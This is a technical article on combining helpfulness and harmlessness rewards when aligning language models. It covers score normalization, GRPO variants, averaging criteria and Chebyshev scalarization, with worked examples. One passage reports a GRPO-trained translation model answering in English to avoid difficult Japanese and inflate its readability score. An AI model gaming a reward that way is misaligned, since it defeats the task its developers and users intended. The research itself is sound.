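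### Equal weights with unequal influence

Suppose the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the harmlessness scores one of 0.5. Write z₁ and z₂ for the standardised scores, meaning the number of standard deviations above the mean. Then

0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂ = 1 × z₁ + 0.25 × z₂ + a constant.

The weights on z₁ and z₂ are 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one. The user would have to enter 0.2 and 0.8 to weight the standardised scores equally.

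When rewards have unequal spreads, training can lower a quality even if it has half the weight. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that a small training step changes each average reward roughly in proportion to its covariance with the weighted sum, measured on the current model's responses. If the two rewards above have a correlation of −0.5, their covariance is also −0.5. Harmlessness has a variance of 0.25, so its covariance with the equally weighted sum is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, and the step makes the model less harmless. If the scores are standardised and weighted equally, each reward's covariance with the sum is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, and both qualities improve.

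### Where the units come from

For training on pairs of responses, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ as

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Only the difference d matters, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that adding a different constant for every prompt doesn't change how well the reward model fits the data. These constants don't change which policy maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, because the policy doesn't choose the prompts. But they do matter once a nonlinear function is applied to the rewards, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues wanted to do, so they first set a zero for each prompt. For harmlessness they used the score of a stock refusal, and for helpfulness the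 estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores.

Scores vary a lot between prompts in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated that 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on one dataset lay between prompts, while human ratings of the same responses showed almost no such variation. They also set a score threshold for each model that kept 30% of the responses in part of another dataset. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of the responses in the first dataset. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality, since the datasets drew their responses from different sources.

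In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The gap measures how predictable the preference is, not how much people care about it. If nearly everybody prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap will be large even though the mistake hardly matters. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats a reference response 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. The scores of these two responses differ by 2.3, slightly more than the gap between responses that win 50% and 90% of the time.

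The learned spread also depends on the training data and on how well the reward model separates good responses from bad ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough to pick the best response on one quality, but a weighted sum of two qualities also depends on the distances between scores. Suppose the reward models gave B, the general medicine answer, (6, 6) instead of (4, 4). The rankings on each quality would stay the same, but B would win at every helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

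### Putting rewards on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to standardise each reward over a dataset. The developer scores a large set of responses and records each reward's mean and standard deviation, then subtracts that mean from every later score and divides the result by that standard deviation. With equal weights, a gain of one standard deviation in helpfulness then offsets a loss of one standard deviation in harmlessness.

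A weight's effect depends on the dataset, because the spread of the scores does. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) scored English-to-Japanese translations for accuracy and readability. For one model, the standard deviations of these scores were 0.093 and 0.225 respectively on social media posts, but 0.047 and 0.161 on speech. If a developer standardised both scores using the standard deviations from the posts, equal weights would act on speech like weights of 0.41 for accuracy and 0.59 for readability on scores standardised for speech.

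Standard deviations over a dataset also mix differences between prompts, which the model can't influence, with differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose 64% of the variance in helpfulness lies between prompts, but only 34% of the variance in harmlessness does. Equal standardised weights would then act like weights of 0.42 on helpfulness and 0.58 on harmlessness when comparing responses to the same prompt.

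*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that are both accurate and short. A fixed weight didn't carry over between datasets because the ranges of accuracy and length differed, so the paper's weighted-sum baseline uses min-max scaling on both over the current candidates. This scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the worst score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

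Normalizing each reward by its range makes the trade-off depend on candidates that nobody would choose. If a fourth medicine response recommends a deadly combination and scores (5, −30), the range of harmlessness grows from 10 to 40, so each point of harmlessness counts for a quarter as much. With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the refusal originally scored 0.6 and the full list 0.4. With the fourth response included, the refusal still scores 0.6, but the full list scores 0.85 because its normalized harmlessness rises from 0 to 0.75.

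In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) train robots using returns rescaled by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. If the recorded range can only grow, one very poor early attempt can reduce an objective's influence for the rest of the run.

Quantile scaling replaces a score with its rank among the reference model's responses. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, do it like this:

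1. For each training prompt, sample 100 responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Give any new response the share of those 100 that it beats, counting ties as half.

Any transformation of the reward that preserves the order of the scores leaves these ranks unchanged, so the zero point and the spacing between scores no longer matter. With 100 samples, the estimated rank is within about 0.14 of the true rank with 95% confidence. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar rank transformation, partly because it spreads the reference model's ranks evenly between 0 and 1 however the original scores were distributed. Wang and colleagues instead set MAP's target levels using quantiles of scores pooled across prompts.

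If the reference model gives each of the three medicine responses a third of the time, the ranks are (5/6, 1/6) for the full list, (1/2, 1/2) for B and (1/6, 5/6) for the refusal. B now lies on the straight line between the other two and ties with them at equal weights. But ranks discard the size of differences. A slightly risky response and a deadly one may have adjacent ranks, and a response that beats all 100 samples can't earn more by improving.

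### Normalising within a group

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which already includes a kind of normalisation. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current model and adds up each response's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability.

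GRPO normalises only the total reward, so the reward with the larger spread still dominates. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, so multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it has no effect. If the rewards are uncorrelated, they all have the same correlation with the advantage.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the two translation scores. A separate language model judged how often each trained model's translations were better than the original model's.

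| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the GRPO model answered in English, which avoided difficult Japanese words and earned a readability score of 0.99. When the same base model learned to translate into Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. GRPO improved readability in Qwen2.5-7B without lowering accuracy, so the problem doesn't always occur. Standardising rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation from an earlier dataset also prevented it, so the remedy seems to be putting rewards on a reasonable scale, whether or not they are standardised within groups.

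Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, independently proposed nearly the same method, because GRPO discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns both, their advantages under GRPO are −0.71 and 0.71. GRPO gives the same advantages if the better response earns only one reward. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the first case and −0.71 and 0.71 in the second. GDPO multiplies the normalised rewards by the user's weights, adds them up and standardises the sums over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

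Over five runs, a small model learning to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It also formatted its outputs correctly more often with GDPO (80.7%) than with GRPO (76.3%). In another test, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy. GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few of the other comparisons. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO also improved both rewards in an image generator, where the rewards' very different spreads had made the weights extremely hard to tune.

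### Why separate normalisation doesn't settle the meaning of a weight

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on the length reward in a larger model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. With GDPO, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness.

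Normalisation may be part of the reason. If 8 of 16 responses are too long, each has a normalised length reward of about −0.97. If only one is too long, it gets −3.75. The penalty for an overlong response therefore grows as such responses become rarer. Halving the weight on length would still leave a penalty of about −1.9 in the second case.

When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Accuracy on AIME also rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing what the reward measured thus made the effect of its weight more predictable than normalising alone had.

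A more basic problem for a steerable model is that group normalisation removes differences between requests in how much the response affects each reward. Suppose a model can answer or refuse each of two requests, one for a recipe and one for instructions for making a weapon. For the recipe, answering is 9 points more helpful and refusing is 1 point more harmless. For the weapon, answering is 1 point more helpful and refusing is 9 points more harmless. With an ordinary weighted sum, the model answers the recipe request and refuses the weapon request at every helpfulness weight between 0.1 and 0.9.

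Normalising each reward within its group turns gaps of 9 points and 1 point into the same number of standard deviations. For both requests, answering then has the higher advantage when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, and refusing has it when the weight is below 0.5. At 0.6 the model learns to give both the recipe and the weapon instructions, and at 0.4 it learns to refuse both. Quantiles calculated separately for each prompt have the same effect. Nearly all weights used to select giving the recipe and refusing the weapon instructions. That outcome is now possible only at 0.5, where answering and refusing tie, although it is still a supported point for the original rewards. The effect will usually be weaker in real groups, which contain more than two kinds of response, but it is a good reason to prefer fixed scales when a user's weights must cover many kinds of prompt.

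One option is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does this when training a model to judge responses, to avoid amplifying small differences. But the rewards then keep their different scales. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO in the tool-calling task, the smaller model never learned the required format.

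### Keeping the meaning of saved weights

Each method makes equal weights mean something different:

| Scale | What equal weights treat as equal | What can change the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | One point from each reward model | A new reward model |
| Standardised over a dataset | One standard deviation in that dataset | Recalculating on other prompts or responses |
| Min-max over candidates | The gap between the worst and best candidate | One extreme candidate |
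| Min-max over a running range | The gap between the worst and best result so far | One extreme result during training |
| Quantiles of the reference model | The same rise in rank for a given prompt | A new reference model |
| Normalised within a group | One standard deviation of the current model's responses to a prompt | Any training step |

Suppose a user has saved raw weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the rewards with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the weights act like 0.8 and 0.2. The developer then installs a new harmlessness model, which raises the standard deviation of the harmlessness scores from 0.5 to 1. The saved weights now act like 0.67 and 0.33. To restore the old trade-off, the developer has to multiply the harmlessness weight by 0.5, the old standard deviation divided by the new one, and then rescale both weights to sum to 1, which gives raw weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

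This correction is exact only if the new scores are a stretched or shifted version of the old ones, but reward models can also differ in how their scores are distributed. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares six models that score videos, after converting their outputs to a scale from 1 to 5. Two put most videos near the bottom of the scale, and two put many near the top. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines 8,192 scores for each of four prompts and finds that their distributions need not follow a bell curve. A gain of one standard deviation can therefore move a response past very different shares of the alternatives, depending on the distribution.

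Fine-tuning the policy doesn't change how many points of one raw score offset a point of another, but it does change any scale based on the current model's responses. *SAW* (2026) gives an example in which the reward for correctness levels off early in training while the reward for format keeps changing. With group normalisation, the same weight on correctness then represents a different number of points at different stages of the run.

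To preserve what a user chose, a system would have to store at least the following with the weights:

- the exact version of each reward model
- the normalisation method and its constants, such as the means and standard deviations, the minimum and maximum, or the reference model's scores
- the prompts, the reference model and the sampling settings used to calculate those constants
- the strength of the KL penalty, β

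Group normalisation has no fixed constants to store, so the system would have to save the standard deviations from the time of the user's choice and convert the weights into an exchange rate between raw scores. Even with this record, the system couldn't tell how a new reward model would score the responses the user liked. Saving some of the responses the user compared, along with the user's choices, would be safer. After any change to the reward models, the system could score those responses again and fit new weights to the same choices. For a user with nonlinear utility, the saved responses should be close to the preferred trade-off.

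## Does the user care about each response or about the average?

The guarantee that every point on the front can be reached with some set of weights relies on mixtures, such as a coin toss between the full list of medicines (A) and a refusal (C). This guarantee is useful only if the user values such mixtures. Someone who asks about medicines usually reads one answer, and with the coin toss that answer is either A or C, neither of which has the mixture's average scores of (5, 5).

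### Two orders of averaging

Write r for the reward vector of an outcome, u for the user's utility function and E for the average over prompts and responses. There are two ways to judge a policy:

utility of the average (SER) = u(E[r])

average utility (ESR) = E[u(r)]

SER stands for scalarized expected return, and ESR stands for expected scalarized return. A return is the total reward from one run of a task. If the task is to write a single reply, the return is that reply's reward vector.

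For a weighted sum the two are equal, because E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂] = w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂]. For any other continuous utility function, apart from a weighted sum plus a constant, they differ for some policy. To see why, suppose they were equal for every policy, including one that gives outcome a with probability q and otherwise outcome b. Then

u(qa + (1 − q)b) = q·u(a) + (1 − q)·u(b)

for all a, b and q. The utility would change at a constant rate along every straight line, which only a linear function does.

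Consider a user whose utility is the lower of the two scores:

| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Always C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, half the time each | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| A, B or C, a third of the time each | (4.67, 4.67) | 4.67 | 1.33 |

If the model gives B with probability p and splits the rest evenly between A and C, the utility of the average is 5 − p and the average utility is 4p. So a user who judges by averages wants the model never to give B, while a user who judges each response wants B every time. For one prompt, mixing responses can't help a user who judges each one, whatever their utility function, because an average of utilities can't exceed the highest of them.

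Linear weights can even leave this user worse off than no tuning. The average utility is four times B's probability, and training with equal weights and β = 1 cuts that probability from one third to 15.5%. The average utility therefore falls from 1.33 to 0.62, even though the utility of the average rises from 4.67 to 4.84.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which utility ranks outcomes by the product of the two rewards. Its figures fit a task with three possible outcomes, (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The products are 9, 16 and 9, so a user who judges each outcome chooses (4, 4). A user who judges averages prefers an even mixture of the other two, because its average rewards, (5, 5), have a product of 25. Linear weights select (9, 1) or (1, 9).

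A user who judges each outcome may still prefer the riskier option. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, consider a user whose utility is r₁² + r₂², so that high scores count for disproportionately more. One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other gives (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The first lottery's average outcome has the higher utility (18 against about 12), but the second lottery has the higher average utility (19.4 against 19) because of its one-in-ten chance of (10, 2).

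### Between one response and very many

Most people use an assistant more than once but not infinitely often. Suppose the user with the lower-score utility receives n responses, averages their scores and takes the lower average. If the model tosses a coin between A and C each time, the user's expected utility depends on n:

| Number of responses | 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
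| Expected utility | 0 | 2.5 | 3.77 | 4.02 | 4.60 |

Getting B every time gives the user a utility of 4 for any n, so the coin toss overtakes it only at 16 responses. A model that remembered its earlier responses could do better by alternating between A and C, which would give the user a utility of 5 after two responses.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, treat the choice of criterion as a choice of timescale. The utility of the average suits effects that build up over many runs of a task, and average utility suits effects that depend on the total from one run. They add a third criterion, returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), which applies the utility function at every step and adds up the results. In one of their examples, a car hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of an impact, so one violent crash is more dangerous than many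 gentle bumps with the same total force. For an assistant, a step might be one reply, a run one conversation, and many runs a year of use.

They argue that all three timescales can matter in the same problem, and give the example of a company whose three workers handle toxic substances. Each day every worker does one of three tasks, with toxicity levels of 70, 25 and 10. The dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus some random variation. Daily utility drops steeply around a dose of 25, and utility over a 30-day month drops around 400. They trained one agent for each criterion and a fourth on the product of all three utilities.

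The agent that optimized only for single days mostly left the workers on the tasks that matched their skills. Everyone's average daily dose stayed below 25, but the most skilled worker got about 17.5 a day, or 525 a month, well over the monthly threshold. The agent trained on average utility over whole months rotated the workers and kept all three monthly doses near 400, though some daily doses were too high. The agent trained on the utility of the average protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third, and the agent trained on the combined utility did this even more.

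Some of these differences don't come from the criteria. The monthly utility scores each worker between 0 and 1 and adds the scores. A worker at the threshold scores 0.5, so three workers near 400 score about 1.5 in total. Giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day scores more than 1.9 under both criteria, which nearly agree because monthly doses vary too little for the order of averaging to matter much. So the agent that balanced the doses hadn't found the best schedule by its own criterion. The agents for the two criteria also used different learning algorithms, with only three training runs each, and Mertens and colleagues describe the experiments as an illustrative proof of concept.

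Their argument doesn't depend on these results, though. They also point to radiotherapy, where doctors limit the damage from each session but need a total dose high enough to kill the tumour.

### Which uses of an assistant are single outcomes?

Vamplew and colleagues recommend maximizing average utility when users care about the outcome of each episode, and the utility of the average outcome when they care about the average over many episodes. The same quantity can fall under either criterion, depending on when its consequences occur. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues give the example of a power plant's emissions. A clean day can make up for a dirty one if the regulator limits the year's total, but not if it fines the plant for each day above a limit.

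A person may act on a medical answer once, and if it harms them, a more careful answer to somebody else doesn't undo that harm. Similarly, an unusually thorough contract for one client doesn't make up for a missing clause in another's. In these cases, average utility is the better criterion because it evaluates each response before averaging.

Code suggestions are closer to repeated use, since a programmer may see hundreds in a week. A concise suggestion can make up for the few seconds lost reading a long-winded one, so average brevity and average usefulness probably summarize the week's suggestions fairly well. But a single suggestion with a security hole can cause serious damage, so the same programmer might judge brevity on average and security one suggestion at a time.

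The developer and the user can also face different timescales. A company that answers a million medical questions has very stable average scores, and it may reasonably care about them because they affect its costs and reputation. Each patient, however, experiences only the answers they receive.

Averaging over prompts can also hide unequal treatment. A model could give full answers about adults' medicines and refuse every question about children's, and still average (5, 5) if both kinds of question were equally common. Average utility would reveal the problem, because every answer is worth 0 to the user with the lower-score utility. But average utility can hide inequality too. If a model's answers are worth 8 to people who write in English and 0 to people who write in Swahili, and the groups are the same size, its average utility is 4, the same as for a model whose answers are worth 4 to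 everyone.

Kim, Suh and colleagues propose an objective that can deal with both problems. It applies one or more utility functions to each outcome, averages each utility separately, and combines the averages with another function, which may be nonlinear. A developer could compute the average utility for each language group and multiply the results, which gives 0 for the unequal model and 16 for the equal one. Multiplying the three workers' average utilities would give about 0.125 for the balanced schedule and almost zero for the one that sacrifices the third worker. Mertens and colleagues give a business reason to watch both levels. A company may care about the average time to complete an order, but a few customers who wait very long can still damage its reputation with bad reviews.

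### When the user can pick from several responses

Mixing becomes useful again if the user, or a system acting for the user, draws several responses and keeps the best. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with responses that are each a number y from 0 to 1. One reward is 1 − y² and the other is 1 − (1 − y)², so increasing y lowers the first and raises the second. Training with equal weights produces y = 0.5 every time, which earns 0.75 on both rewards.

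Suppose some users care only about the first reward and others only about the second, and each user draws two responses and keeps the better one. The best model then spreads its responses evenly over the scale, and users get about 0.83 on the reward they care about. With more draws, the best model concentrates its responses towards the two ends.

The user who wants B can benefit from variety too, as long as B is among the responses. Four draws from the reference model, which gives A, B and C equally often, include B about 80% of the time, but four draws from a coin toss between A and C never include it.

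### What it costs to train for each criterion

For single responses, average utility is easy to train for. The developer calculates u(r(x, y)) for each response y to prompt x and uses it as an ordinary reward. With the lower score as the reward and β = 1, the tuned model gives B with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or 96.5%. This is still linear scalarization in a sense, because the developer has added the lower score as a new reward dimension and given it all the weight. But a user who can adjust only the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness can't add that dimension.

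The utility of the average is harder to train for, because the value of a more harmless response depends on the model's average scores, which the trainer has to estimate from a sample. Errors in that estimate can bias the gradient even if they average to zero. With a logarithmic utility, the gradient is one divided by the average score. If the true average is 5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the estimated gradient averages about 0.208 instead of 0.2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes earlier methods' need for more samples to this bias. It presents an estimator that restores the usual rate, at which halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples.

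Average utility becomes harder to train for when a task has several steps. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the best total from now on equals the reward for the next step plus the best total after that. Past rewards don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to every option, but this fails when the utility is nonlinear.

The outcomes in the example from Kim, Suh and colleagues could come from a task in which the agent first earns (1, 1) and then chooses among (8, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 8). Choosing (3, 3) gives the total with the highest product, (4, 4). If the first step had earned (2, 0) instead, the totals would be (10, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 8), with products of 0, 15 and 16, so the agent should switch to (0, 8), as Kim, Suh and colleagues also report. An agent that ignored the past would choose (3, 3) in both cases, because it has the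 highest product on its own.

Dependence on past rewards can also encourage gambling. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond et al., 2022) gives the example of investment bankers before 2008, whose salaries were safe but whose bonuses depended on their returns. After a loss, only an increasingly risky strategy could still earn a bonus. An assistant might take similar risks if its utility depended on whether a conversation's total score passed a threshold.

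The usual remedy is to add the running total of past reward vectors to the agent's input and to make each step's scalar reward the change in utility it causes. In the example with (1, 1) and then (3, 3), the product rises from 0 to 1 and then to 16, so the scalar rewards are 1 and 15. They add up to the final utility, so a standard algorithm can maximise it. A language model already has the earlier turns of a conversation in its input, but it would have to infer their reward scores unless the developer supplied them. If the utility covered a month of separate conversations, the running total would have to be stored between them.

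Developers sometimes add small bonuses to speed up learning. With ordinary rewards, they can design these bonuses so that the best policy stays the same. Vamplew and colleagues note that the bonuses may change which policy is best if a nonlinear utility function acts on the total reward.

### Covering users whose utility is unknown

If users judge each outcome, a developer who offers only the policies on the Pareto front of averages may omit some that users would prefer. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues show this with five imaginary vaccines, rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. One averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness. Another averages 3.7 and 1.85, so the Pareto front excludes it. But its safety score is never below 2, while the first vaccine has a 20% chance of scoring 1. A cautious patient who will be vaccinated once could sensibly choose the second.

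They therefore compare whole distributions of outcomes. Roughly, one policy ESR-dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed both levels in any pair, and more likely for some pair. The ESR set contains every policy that no other policy ESR-dominates, in this example the two vaccines above. Learning whole distributions takes a lot of data, and their algorithm needed about 120,000 simulated trials to identify the set.

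They also offer a second test, which compares how likely each policy is to stay at or below both levels, and they treat the two tests as interchangeable. The second test can give the wrong answer for users who want balance. For example, by this test the coin toss between A and C dominates a coin toss between a perfect answer, (10, 10), and a worthless one, (0, 0), because it is never more likely to stay at or below any two levels and is less likely to for levels of 5 and 5. But the user with the lower-score utility gets 0 from the mixture of A and C and an average of 5 from the alternative. Their theorem assumes that a higher score on one quality never makes a gain in the other more valuable. Their later definitions drop this condition, and users who want both qualities in the same response violate it.

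*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by defining dominance directly in terms of utility. One policy dominates another if their distributions differ and its average utility is at least as high for every utility function that never falls when a reward rises. A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues prove that every policy that is uniquely best for some such utility function meets this definition. Always giving B is uniquely best for the user with the lower-score utility, so it is distributionally Pareto-optimal even though its averages are below those of the coin toss.

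But this definition is very permissive. In the medicine example, every mixture of A, B and C is distributionally Pareto-optimal, including the untuned reference model. Any other mixture must give at least one of the three responses less often, and a user who values only responses that score at least as high as that one would be worse off. Guaranteeing distributional Pareto-optimality therefore rules out little when responses involve trade-offs.

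To build a menu, Cai and colleagues generated 20 varied utility functions with small neural networks and trained one policy for each. On five simulated tasks, they drew 100 random requirements and measured how likely the most suitable policy in each menu was to meet each one. For a hopping robot, the average probability was 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the best competing method. For a treasure-hunting task, it was 0.90, compared with 0.85. Their policies for the hopping robot were also better by the standard measures, so some of the improvement may come from more effective training.

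### Nonlinear utilities in a language model

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, apply this idea to a single language model, which reads the number of a utility function instead of a list of weights. The method works like this:

1. Generate a library of varied utility functions, each of which always rises when any reward rises.
2. Score every response in the training data with the reward models, and find the function by which it ranks highest relative to the other responses.
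3. Add that function's number to the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the response.
4. Optionally, let the model generate new responses, label them in the same way and train on the good ones.

This could give a user B where weights on helpfulness and harmlessness can't. Suppose the library contains three functions, close to helpfulness, harmlessness and the lower of the two scores. A ranks highest by helpfulness, C by harmlessness and B by the lower score. The model would learn to give B whenever the prompt contained the third function's number.

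The user still has to find the right function. They can enter a weight vector, which the system converts into target scores before picking the function that gives those scores the highest value. This is questionable, because different utility functions have no common scale, and a function that gives high values to everything would be picked too often. Alternatively, the user can rate a few example responses, and the system picks the function whose values are closest to the ratings. This seems better suited to people who can recognise a good answer but can't describe it in numbers.

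Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are distributionally Pareto-optimal, but the proof assumes that the model already maximises average utility for every function in the library. Fine-tuning on labelled responses doesn't ensure this. Their graphs show better Pareto fronts than those of three competing methods, but they plot average rewards, so a model that gives balanced answers can look the same as one that alternates between extremes. Training for ten preferences on an assistant task took about 11 GPU hours, compared with about 727 for the method that trains separate models.

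In the UC-MOA study, 12 volunteers also compared single responses to five prompts about being funny or helpful. They chose the UC-MOA response over that of a competing method in 46 of 60 votes. Some commented that UC-MOA's answers balanced comedy with solid advice, while the other method's were sometimes funny but off-topic, or helpful but bland. This fits the idea that people want balance within each response. But the volunteers had been told to choose the response that better satisfied both objectives, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged the responses without that instruction. The 60 votes also covered only five pairs of responses, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. A more direct test would be to give people a week with a model that compromises within each response and a week with one that alternates between objectives, and then ask which they want to keep.

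## What do Chebyshev and other nonlinear scalarizations change?

A user who always wants response B, the general answer that mentions a pharmacist, can't get it from a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. But a developer can keep the two weights and change the function that combines the scores. The best-known alternative is Chebyshev scalarization, which judges an outcome by whichever quality falls furthest short of its target.

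### The largest weighted shortfall

The method needs an ideal point z, which combines the best achievable score on each quality, or slightly more. Usually no single outcome reaches all of these scores at once. The developer looks for the outcome r that minimises

the largest of w₁(z₁ − r₁), w₂(z₂ − r₂), and so on for any further qualities.

For the three medicine responses the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, B wins:

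| Response | Weighted shortfall in helpfulness | Weighted shortfall in harmlessness | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the full list | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, the general answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C, the refusal | 5 | 0 | 5 |

B also wins at any other helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625. On a graph, the outcomes whose largest weighted shortfall is at most some number c fill a quadrant that is open towards the upper right. Lowering c moves its corner towards the ideal point, and the last achievable outcome left inside the quadrant wins. The corner can reach outcomes in a dent in the frontier that the straight line of a weighted sum can't.

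In fact every Pareto-optimal point P wins for some weights, whatever the shape of the front:

1. Take an ideal point above P on every dimension, and make each weight proportional to 1/(zᵢ − Pᵢ). All of P's weighted shortfalls are then equal.
2. If another achievable point does at least as well as P, none of its weighted shortfalls is larger than P's, so it scores at least as high as P on every dimension.
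3. Since nothing dominates P, that other point must have exactly the same scores as P.

Qiu and colleagues prove this for reinforcement learning, with or without randomisation. They add a small constant to the ideal point to avoid division by zero in step 1 for a point like A, which already has the best helpfulness.

The reverse doesn't quite hold, because some weights can also select dominated outcomes. Suppose a fourth response scores (4, 3), as helpful as B but less harmless. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, this response and B have the same largest weighted shortfall, 3.6, so training could produce either.

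### Smoothing the maximum

Only the worst quality affects the maximum, so the training signal jumps whenever a different quality becomes the worst. Many developers therefore minimise a smooth version:

τ · log( exp(w₁(z₁ − r₁)/τ) + exp(w₂(z₂ − r₂)/τ) + … )

With m qualities, this exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by at most τ log m. Every quality now counts a little, so B beats the (4, 3) response.

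The smoothing parameter τ determines how much weight the worst quality gets. The gradient gives each quality a weight proportional to wᵢ · exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)/τ). When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the worst quality. When τ is large, the exponentials are all close to 1, so the weights are roughly the original wᵢ and the method behaves like a weighted sum. With equal weights, B wins only if τ is below about 6.1. A deeper dent requires a smaller τ, but a developer usually doesn't know how deep the dents are.

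Other concave functions can also favour balance. A power utility, w₁r₁ᵖ + w₂r₂ᵖ, equals the weighted sum when p = 1 and penalises low scores more as p falls. With equal weights, B wins if p is below about 0.76. But a fixed exponent can't reach every dent. If B scored only (1, 1), a power utility with p = 0.5 would give it 1 whatever the weights, while the better of A and C would always get at least 1.58. Chebyshev scalarization would still select B at equal weights, because its largest weighted shortfall would be 4.5, compared with 5 for A and C. Power utilities also measure scores from zero, and reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero.

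### Each response or the average?

So far the function has applied to the scores of single responses. A developer can instead apply it to the model's average scores, which gives a different winner:

| Policy | Average of each response's largest weighted shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall of the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 3 | 3 |
| A or C, half the time each | 5 | 2.5 |

The first version uses average utility, and a perfectly trained model would give B every time. Under the second version, the coin toss scores higher than B. If the model can randomise, every Pareto-optimal average already maximises some ordinary weighted sum, so a Chebyshev score adds no new Pareto-optimal averages.

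### The weighted sum inside a Chebyshev score

When the function applies to averages, Chebyshev scalarization is itself a weighted sum whose weights adapt during training. Qiu and colleagues start from the fact that the largest of several numbers is also their highest possible weighted average, since one can put all the weight on the largest. The problem becomes

minimise over policies, the maximum over v, of v₁w₁(z₁ − J₁) + v₂w₂(z₂ − J₂) + …

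Here the user sets w, and v is a second list of non-negative weights that add up to one. The paper also writes each zᵢ as a maximum over policies, so it calls the whole problem min-max-max. When the achievable set is convex, we can swap the minimum and the maximum by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. So for some fixed v, the Chebyshev solution also has the highest ordinary weighted sum, with weights proportional to v₁w₁ and v₂w₂.

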